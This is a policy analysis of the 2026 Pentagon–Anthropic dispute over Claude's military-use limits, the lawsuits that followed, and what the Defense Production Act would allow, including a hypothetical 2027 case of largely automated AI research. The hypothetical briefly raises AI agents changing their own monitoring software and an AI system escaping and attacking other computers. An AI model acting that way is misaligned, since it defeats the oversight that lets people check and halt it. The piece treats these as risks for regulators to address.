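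Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reported that Claude was then the only AI model on the military's classified systems. A defense official told the outlet before the meeting, "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them."

Amodei refused on Thursday. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, an order that government lawyers later conceded had no basis in statute.

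### The two sides' reasons

Hegseth's main argument was about control. In his post on Friday he demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave more reasons in a four-page memorandum on March 2. He wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the military beyond what the law required, and that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also complained that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

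The Pentagon denied wanting either use that Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On that account, the dispute was over who should set the limits.

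Anthropic's reasons were both technical and political. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be. Amodei also thought AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that Anthropic supported military uses of AI in general and had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

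### The designation and two lawsuits

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, using two procurement laws. Michael nevertheless emailed Amodei the next morning about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter that day. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company would go to court.

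It sued on March 9 in two places, because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The two courts reached opposite results:

| | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military procurement laws | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
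| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Designation set aside | Designation in force, with Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26. She wrote that if officials were worried about the chain of command, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). In August she ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also held that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company a saboteur.

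The appeals court in Washington was considering a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought Anthropic's good intentions made no difference. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for its conduct in refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, but not what she called a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*).

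On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (summarized in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November, and the two sides have announced no settlement. The Pentagon has been replacing Claude, and in September it was set to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

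### What Hegseth might have ordered

The government appears never to have invoked the Act against Anthropic. Judge Lin's 59-page August order details the dispute and mentions the Act only as a threat Hegseth made on February 24. The government came closest to compulsion on February 27, when Hegseth wrote that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. Neither man cited the Act, and Anthropic had already offered to help.

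It is also unclear what an order would have required. According to the account Judge Lin accepted, Hegseth spoke of making Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions, which might mean only changing the contract. But a senior official told Axios that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt the model itself, "without any safeguards". Whether the order would have been legal depends heavily on which of these he meant, and both differ from an ordinary request that a company fill the government's order first.

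### Earlier access to the existing model

The Pentagon's simplest option would be to use the priority power in section 101(a) to place a DO-rated order for Claude. If Anthropic then ran short of computing capacity, it would have to serve the military before its unrated customers. The government's best argument is that this would be routine, because defense agencies already use ratings to buy software and computing services, and Anthropic was already selling them Claude.

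Anthropic would have little ground for refusing a rated order altogether. Its best argument would be that a rating affects how soon a buyer is served but not the other terms of the sale. A company may reject a rated order from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale, so under this argument the Pentagon would get Claude sooner but with the same two limits.

Neither the Act nor the Commerce Department's rules explain how priority applies to a service that many customers use at once. Each rated order needs a delivery date, but a customer who sends requests to a model all day wants reserved capacity. Officials could get around this by ordering a fixed amount of use each month. They would have more trouble with new versions. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it, so an order for one version might not cover the next.

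None of this would have helped Hegseth much, because he already had access to Claude and objected to the terms. In April, while the dispute continued, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a more powerful model, before making it available outside the company, and later gave government partners early access. News outlets reported that month that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

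### The same model without limits on its use

Rozenshtein thinks this was the most likely demand. The government would argue that Claude without the two restrictions is the same product on different terms, and facts from the lawsuit support that argument. The restrictions on military use exist only in the contract. Anthropic cannot enforce them technically or directly see how the military uses Claude. Removing the two clauses would not change the software, although Claude might still refuse some requests because of its training.

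The government could try either of two powers in Title I. If it used the priority power, Anthropic could again point to its regular terms of sale. The Pentagon might answer that Anthropic has no fixed terms, because it lets the military do things it forbids other customers to do. But the military's terms had included these two limits from the start, so Anthropic would have the stronger argument.

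Commerce could then override that argument by directing Anthropic to accept the order. Hegseth could not do this himself, because AI falls within Commerce's share of the Title I powers. He would have needed the commerce secretary's help or a new delegation from Trump. That might have delayed him, but he and the commerce secretary both work for Trump.

The government's case looks stronger under the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this broad language arguably favors the government, though he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Bullock, who had defended the legality of Biden's reporting rule, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

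Anthropic's best reply is that the limits are part of its product and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. This reply works better for autonomous weapons than for mass surveillance. Anthropic presents the limit on autonomous weapons largely as a statement of what Claude can safely do, much as a company might refuse to certify its truck engine for use in helicopters. Its objection to mass surveillance is harder to present as a product specification. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, but it would presumably still object if a model did the job perfectly.

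A defense consultant suggested another argument to Axios, that the Act speeds up commercially available products and the military's Claude is custom-built. This argument is weak because the government has used priority ratings for missiles and the B-2 bomber, which aren't sold commercially.

The Act's text does not make clear whether "conditions" can include the terms of a private company's contract. Officials who allocated metal during the Korean War added limits on its use, whereas Hegseth would have removed a seller's limits for the benefit of the government as a customer. A court might doubt that this counts as allocation. The Act does not specify what happens when a supplier believes the buyer's intended use is unsafe.

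### A retrained model

The most extreme demand would be for Anthropic to train a version of Claude without its built-in safeguards. The government would rely on its power to require "acceptance and performance" of a contract by anyone it finds capable, and Anthropic is plainly capable of training Claude. The government could also argue that retraining Claude counts as "development" under the Act's definition of services.

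Anthropic could respond by citing Baker's view that a duty to provide products a company does not ordinarily supply "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine supports the same conclusion. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than a model with fewer contract terms does. The facts in the lawsuit strengthen this argument, since changing Claude's behavior through training means producing a different model.

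But Baker's test depends on what a company ordinarily supplies, and Anthropic supplies custom models. Since 2025 it has offered Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. That year the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial Claude was refusing some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency. The Pentagon could argue that it wanted more of a service Anthropic already provided to federal customers. Anthropic would answer that adapting a model for disease research is very different from removing safeguards it considers essential. The Act contains no test for when a modified product becomes a new one, or for how much work an order can require before a company is no longer "capable" of filling it.

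A retraining order would also be awkward to enforce. The Act exempts employment contracts, so engineers who objected could resign. Anthropic could not promise that a training run would produce the behavior the Pentagon wanted by a particular date.

#### The FBI and Apple

The closest precedent arose under a different law, the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI relied on it to try to make Apple write software that would help unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that the government was asking the court for authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The best-known case, in California, ended without a ruling after the FBI found another way into the phone.

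Like Apple, Anthropic would have faced an order to build something that weakened protections it had chosen for its own product. But the government would start from a stronger position, because the Defense Production Act explicitly lets the president compel companies to perform contracts, while the All Writs Act fills gaps in court procedure. The New York ruling therefore helps Anthropic mostly as an example of judicial reluctance. A judge who thought Congress had never considered retraining an AI model could still read "acceptance and performance" narrowly, but could not say that Congress had granted no power of compulsion.

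#### Is retraining compelled speech?

Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining would violate the First Amendment. During training, a developer decides how a model should answer questions, including moral and political ones. If those decisions are editorial choices, like a newspaper's, an order to reverse them would make Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some choices about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression. But the case was about social media feeds, and several justices were unsure how far the principle extends.

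The government would have some good answers. The retrained model would run on military systems, where users would know that the Pentagon had ordered the changes and would be unlikely to mistake the model's answers for Anthropic's opinions. Much of the model's work might also not resemble speech. Identifying vehicles in drone footage, for example, is closer to radar detection than to editing. Anthropic's case would be stronger if the order required it to train a model to argue for a position.

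Neither of the 2026 rulings decided this question. Judge Lin held that Anthropic's public arguments about its limits were protected speech, but she did not hold that Claude's training is. A company that receives an order under the Act might still use her reasoning to claim that officials issued the order as punishment for criticism. The appeals court's ruling makes that claim harder to win in Washington if the company has also refused a contract term.

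### How a threat works without an order

Hegseth could put pressure on Anthropic without a strong legal case. Baker observed in 2021 that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation. A threatened company has to consider the consequences of being wrong about the law. Bullock thought that if an order came, Anthropic would probably comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and ask a court to block the order within days. Anthropic would then be working on the government's terms while it challenged the order. An executive might therefore prefer to negotiate, which would leave no order for a judge to review.

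Anthropic faced more pressure because, by the time of the meeting, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement.

Yet the threat failed against Anthropic itself, which refused within two days. The Act may have frightened the company less than Hegseth's other option, the designation. Under a rated order, the Pentagon would have paid Anthropic's normal price, and the Act's fines are tiny for a company of that size, though individuals could also go to prison. Anthropic estimated that the designation and related restrictions could eliminate half to all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

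Hegseth has not publicly explained why he chose the designation. One likely reason is that it required nothing from Anthropic. An order under the Act would have left the military relying on a company that was fighting it in court, whereas a designation could take effect at once and warn other suppliers. Henderson similarly wrote in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

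### A risk and a necessity

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to national security. Judge Lin agreed, and counted the threat to use the Act, Michael's friendly email and the later talks about Mythos as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models.

The contradiction is only partial. A military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the distrust matters more as the dependence grows. Thayer (2026) takes roughly this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, and argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

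Whether Hegseth's two positions are compatible depends on which order he had in mind. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down the Claude models already on military systems, and officials had tested them before use. He could therefore consistently have demanded those models without limits while distrusting whatever Anthropic trained next. A retraining order is much harder to reconcile with the designation. In court, the Pentagon said its real concern was that Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter" a model before delivering it. If officials believed that, it would have been strange to order an unwilling Anthropic to train a new model for use in war.

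### Reactions in Congress and on the right

Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected the day after the meeting. Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The senators also warned in a statement that using the Act as a weapon would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. They had some reason to worry, because the Act was due to expire that September. However, there is no evidence that the Anthropic dispute shortened Congress's later extension.

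Critics on the right focused on the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk rather than on its threat to use priority powers. *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the designation "punishment, not policy". The Cato Institute joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology group, filed a separate supporting brief with Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation filed another.

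Rozenshtein pointed out that Republicans had called Biden's reporting requirement "overreach" when companies only had to provide information. The Pentagon's threat to use the Act went much further, but it drew less attention from Republicans.

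## What the Act would allow after a warning about automated AI research

The Pentagon threatened Anthropic because it wanted to use the company's product more freely. Officials worried about automated AI research would instead want to know what a developer's systems were doing inside the company, and might want the developer to test them, slow them down or turn them off. Presidents have not used the Act for that purpose, so the clearest way to judge what it would allow is to work through a hypothetical case.

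Suppose that on March 1, 2027, with the Act still in force, a senior researcher at a frontier developer tells the Commerce Department that AI systems now do most of the company's research. Six months earlier they did about a quarter, roughly the share Anthropic estimated for itself in August 2026. Managers still set the goals, but AI agents choose most of the experiments, run them and decide what to try next. The company plans to start training its next model on April 12, and the researcher doubts that anyone at the company fully understands the model's design. The company has 500,000 AI chips, of which 250,000 serve customers, 150,000 run experiments and research agents, and 100,000 will train the new model.

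### Learning what the company is doing

Commerce's quickest option is a section 705 demand to this one company rather than an industrial base survey. An official would first have to define the inquiry's scope and purpose. A suitable purpose would be to find out how much of the research behind the models defense agencies buy is done by AI systems, and whether those agencies can rely on the results. That purpose relates much more closely to the Act than a general worry about AI.

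Officials could then ask the company:

- what share of last month's experiments AI agents proposed, ran and interpreted, and what the share was six months earlier
- how many chips the research agents used, and how many agents worked at once
- which decisions needed a person's approval, and how often that person said no
- whether agents had changed any of the software that monitors them
- how the best unreleased model compares with the best released one
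- who could halt the agents, and how long that would take

The company might object that questions about approval and monitoring have nothing to do with industrial supply. The government could reasonably answer that the Pentagon can't judge a supplier's reliability if the supplier doesn't know how its own product was developed. The government would have more trouble defending a question about when the company expects its systems to outperform all its researchers, and the answer would be only an opinion.

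Testimony and records may be more useful than written answers. Officials could question engineers under oath and require the company to keep its agents' logs, which it might otherwise delete. They could also inspect "premises or property", which probably covers reading logs on the company's servers. The inspection power probably does not extend to running an unreleased model for days on the company's chips. Officials would need the company's consent or an order under Title I to do that.

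The Paperwork Reduction Act would not delay a demand like this, because its approval process applies only when identical questions go to ten or more people or organizations. But the Act's regulations presume that a questionnaire sent to all or most of an industry meets that threshold, even if the industry has only six companies.

For a wider inquiry, Commerce could ask the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for emergency clearance. Commerce must need the information urgently for its mission and must show, for example, that the normal process would probably cause public harm or that something unforeseen has happened. OMB can then approve the questions in days instead of months, and the approval can last up to 180 days. Emergency clearance may save less time than this suggests, because Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security already has a general clearance for its surveys. Even with a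 90-day deadline from the president, the bureau took 88 days to send out its AI survey in January 2024.

A demand to one company could go out within days, as the Korean War subpoena to Westside Ford did. A cooperative developer might answer most of the questions by mid-March. One that fought the subpoena in court could probably delay its answers past April 12, and it would have some reason to try if it thought answering might mean losing the training run.

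### Redirecting computing power to safety tests

If the answers were alarming, officials might want independent tests before the new training run began. An agency could place a priority-rated order for those tests, provided that one of the three responsible secretaries had determined that a program covering them promoted the national defense. The homeland security secretary could plausibly make that determination for tests of whether a model can attack critical infrastructure.

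A DO order placed on March 15 would give the company until April 5 to accept or reject it, and a DX order until March 29. Officials could shorten either deadline to hours if the order were for emergency preparedness. That would be reasonable if an AI system had escaped and was attacking other companies' computers, but a rise in the share of research that is automated is not clearly an actual or imminent disaster.

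The developer's best ground for refusal would be that it doesn't sell what the government wants. It sells access to its released models, so an agency could order a great deal of access and run its own tests. But no customer can buy the unreleased model, and the developer tests that model only for itself. Commerce could override the refusal, but it is unsettled whether the Act can make a company supply something new. An agency could instead give the rated order to an outside testing company. That company would have to pass the rating to its cloud provider, so it would get computing power quickly, but the rating would not make the developer hand over its unreleased model.

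Suppose the developer accepts an order for tests that need 20,000 chips for 30 days, or 600,000 chip-days. At an illustrative price of $50 per chip-day, the government would pay $30 million. The order would take 4 percent of the developer's capacity for the month, and the developer can choose which unrated work to displace. It could take all 20,000 chips from its customers and leave the research agents running at full speed.

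A priority-rated order is therefore a poor way to slow or stop the research. To be sure of crowding it out, the government would have to buy time on all 500,000 chips, which would cost $750 million for 30 days. It would also need a genuine use for all that time, because the priority rules do not let buyers place rated orders for more than they need.

Allocation would give officials more control over where the computing power came from. Commerce could order a set-aside, for example by requiring developers and cloud companies to reserve 5 percent of their chips for rated safety tests. This company would reserve 25,000 chips, enough for the tests above. Commerce could also issue a directive requiring the company to use a specific cluster.

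Computing power would be easier to allocate than most research resources. Cloud companies already sell it by the hour, so officials would have a standard unit and a market price, much as they had with steel in 1951. They would still need to specify where the chips are and how they are linked, as well as how many they need, because 20,000 chips in one building with fast links can do work that the same chips spread across 50 sites cannot.

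Under Commerce's rules, as under the Energy Department's, allocation is a fallback for when rated orders are not enough. Commerce must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers. If the government had not yet tried a rated order, it would struggle to show that rated orders were not enough. Once it had shown this, it could move quickly, as FEMA did with protective equipment in 2020.

### Coordinating rival developers

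A developer that paused its research alone might simply let a competitor overtake it. It might be more willing if its rivals paused too, but competitors who agree to limit research or delay products risk prosecution and private lawsuits under the antitrust laws. Section 708 of the Act deals with this problem through voluntary agreements, which give the companies a legal defense if they follow a set procedure:

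1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs.
2. The official consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching companies, and gets the attorney general's approval to proceed.
3. Companies draft the agreement at meetings that a government official chairs and antitrust officials attend. The government must give at least seven days' public notice of each meeting, though it can close the meeting to protect secrets.
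4. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose.
5. The agreement takes effect for up to five years. The companies can then adopt "plans of action", which contain the practical details.

The defense covers only conduct within the agreement's scope, and the company must prove that it followed the rules. The company loses the defense if an opponent shows that it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. The defense extends to similar state laws but not to foreign ones, so a developer with European customers would still have to consider the European Union's competition rules.

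The Trump administration turned to section 708 in 2026 for munitions. In a June 11 memorandum, Trump found that conditions might pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", The Jerusalem Post reported. The memorandum proposed voluntary agreements to address limited production capacity, supply chain problems and parts that take a long time to make. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant defense secretary for industrial base policy, had been pushing for the idea for nine months, according to *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026). He wanted officials to describe supply problems to the companies and let them "work together, essentially collude" on solutions.

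Cadenazzi's plan shows that the current administration is willing to let competitors cooperate. But missile suppliers would cooperate to increase production, while AI developers might agree to limit their work. The attorney general could easily approve an agreement to share warnings, test methods and evidence of sabotage by AI agents, and companies might not need the legal defense for much of that. The defense would be far more useful for an agreement to cap the number of chips doing automated research, but such a cap would be much harder to justify as the least restrictive option.

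Section 708 is also slow. The waiting periods total 17 days if officials observe them one after the other, and drafting takes additional time. FEMA held a public meeting on a pandemic agreement in May 2020, and the agreement took effect that August. At that pace, the AI developers would have an agreement in early June 2027, almost two months after the new model started training. Officials could save some time by preparing a draft before any warning came.

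A voluntary agreement can't bind a company that refuses to join, and one fast-moving holdout might make the others leave. But section 708 is exempt from the sunset clause, so officials could still use it to bring developers together if the Act lapsed.

### Could allocation stop the research?

The Act does not expressly authorize the president to ban research or shut down an AI system. To stop the April 12 training run, a president would have to act indirectly, by controlling what the company could do with its chips.

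The argument would be that chips and data centers are "materials" and "facilities", and rented computing is a "service", so the president can allocate all of them under section 101(a) and attach conditions. Commerce could therefore issue an allotment limiting each developer to, say, 15,000 chips for research directed by AI agents until it passed certain tests. The company in this case would have to cut its research agents and their experiments by up to 90 percent. A second allotment could keep the 100,000 training chips from running the new model.

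The best precedent for using an allocation power to halt a private industry predates the Act. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, mainly to move miners and equipment to copper and other metals that the war effort needed. It relied on a wartime law that gave the president power to allocate materials and facilities in almost the same words as section 101(a). The mine owners sued for compensation, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing.

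The board closed the mines because it wanted their workers and equipment for something else. A president who halted a training run would mainly want to prevent the run, and might leave the chips idle. That would be hard to describe as allocating a scarce resource. The government would have a stronger case if it gave the chips to safety testers or military users, but it would then need enough real work to keep them busy. If it paid the market price of $50 per chip-day, 100,000 chips would cost $150 million for 30 days.

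Section 101(b) adds an obstacle that did not exist in 1942. If an order amounted to controlling the general distribution of chips in the civilian market, the president would first have to make the two findings about scarcity and civilian hardship. A president might avoid this requirement by allocating rented computing, which is a service, or by limiting the order to a single company. But the second option would conflict with Commerce's rule about sharing the burden fairly.

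A court would probably also apply the major questions doctrine. Pausing a frontier developer's research could affect hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the Act does not mention pauses or AI. Congress is considering bills that would grant explicit power to block or shut down AI models, which suggests that many members think the government lacks it. Judges usually give little weight to bills that have not passed, so these bills support the company's case but do not settle it. The government would have the better argument if it could show a specific military or infrastructure danger and if the pause were short and clearly defined.

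Officials would also struggle to enforce the order. They would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary software work, but the methods an agent uses to speed up a customer's database might also speed up training. The company could move experiments to foreign firms' data centers abroad. It could also learn to do more with its remaining 15,000 chips.

An order that the courts would eventually strike down might still stop a training run for a while. The company might comply under protest while it asked a judge to block the order, as Bullock expected Anthropic to do. If Commerce issued the order on April 9, the Friday before training was due to begin, the company might need days or weeks to get it suspended, which would be enough time for some tests. But a president who lost would have given the courts a reason to read the Act narrowly next time.

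### What H.R. 7688 would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, would rewrite several of the provisions that matter in this scenario. Its main effects would be:

| Subject | Present law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for rated orders and allocation | "Necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defense | "Necessary" |
| Controlling general civilian distribution of a material | Two findings about scarcity and hardship | The same findings, plus a declared emergency or disaster; one-year limit, with one extension of up to 180 days |
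| Test for information demands | "Necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion | "Necessary"; no sensitive personal information |
| Maximum fine under Title I and section 705 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Where to challenge government action under the Act | Ordinary federal courts | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Voluntary agreements | At least ten days' consultation with antitrust officials before approaching companies | Consultation still required, but no ten-day minimum |

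The Congressional Research Service reads the emergency condition as covering all of Title I, but the bill's text adds it only to section 101(b), which limits control over the general distribution of materials. So an agency could still place a rated order for safety tests without a declared emergency. The condition would apply to broad control of AI chips, but a president could meet it by declaring a national emergency, as Trump did for energy in 2025.

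The new test for information demands might matter more, because Commerce would have to show that each answer was necessary. Under present law, it can argue that almost any question about a developer's reliability is "appropriate". The change would give the developer a better chance of resisting questions about its agents' future abilities. The ban on collecting sensitive personal information would be a smaller obstacle, since officials care much more about what the agents do than about individual employees.

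The higher fine would change little, since $100,000 is less than 0.1% of the illustrative $140 million cost of a large training run. The bill keeps the one-year prison term.

The restriction on lawsuits could help the government, because every challenge to an order under the Act would go to the Washington appeals court that ruled against Anthropic. Appeals judges normally work from a written record and do not hear witnesses, and that process might not suit a dispute over how an AI system behaves.

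H.R. 7688 would also create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the committee of officials that coordinates the Act. The subcommittee would study how technologies such as AI, biotechnology and semiconductors affect activities essential to the national defense, and how agencies and industries could use them to become more efficient. It could study automated research as part of this work, but the bill gives it no power of its own to demand a company's records. Its work would feed into an annual report, and in this scenario a company's research could change completely between reports.

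A less prominent part of the bill, which would require Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security to set up reserve units of private experts, may be more useful. The experts would train in advance and join the government temporarily in a defense emergency. Commerce's small survey staff probably could not read a research agent's logs, but the department could recruit reservists who can. The best candidates might work for the company under investigation or for its rivals, so the bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest. Even if the bill became law on December 11, 2026, the deadlines for writing the rules and setting up the units would run to about June 2028.

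The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to 0 on April 15. No senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. Warren Davidson, the bill's Republican sponsor, also proposed adding it to the annual defense bill in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212, including a renewal of the Act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA* and Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Neither article mentions Davidson's other changes, so the House may not have adopted them all.

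The defense bill may now move quickly. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining it with a stopgap funding measure before December 11 (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). A combined bill could include Davidson's changes, a plain extension of the Act, or neither.

### State laws and federal bills outside the Act

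Several states have passed laws that require AI developers to report on safety, without relying on the Defense Production Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

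California's law fits this scenario best. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. It also protects employees with safety responsibilities who report serious dangers, and the researcher who contacted Commerce might be one of them. A state official might therefore know something about the research agents before any federal official did. But the company would write the summaries, and it might not regard heavy automation as a catastrophic risk.

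New York's shorter deadline would help only after an incident, so a company whose agents took over most of its research without an accident would have nothing to report. An Illinois auditor could check whether the company was following its safety framework, but the first audits would come too late for a training run in April 2027. None of the three laws gives a state the federal government's power to put safety tests ahead of other work.

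The federal proposals come closer to filling the Act's largest gap, the lack of a clear power to stop anything. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that would each set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that a separate bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm". None has become law.

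| Proposal | Main difference from the others | What it would add in this case |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | A regulator that could evaluate the model and block it if dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | A check before customers got the model, though perhaps after the company had used it for research |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Direct knowledge of the research agents, and a way to slow them |
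| Homeland Security shutdown bill | Orders to shut down AI systems | An explicit power to turn off the agents, if officials judged them dangerous enough |

The SAFE AI Act fits the problem best, because its evaluators could watch the automation increase instead of waiting for someone to report it. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. That is 15 months after the company planned to start training the model that its AI agents had largely designed.
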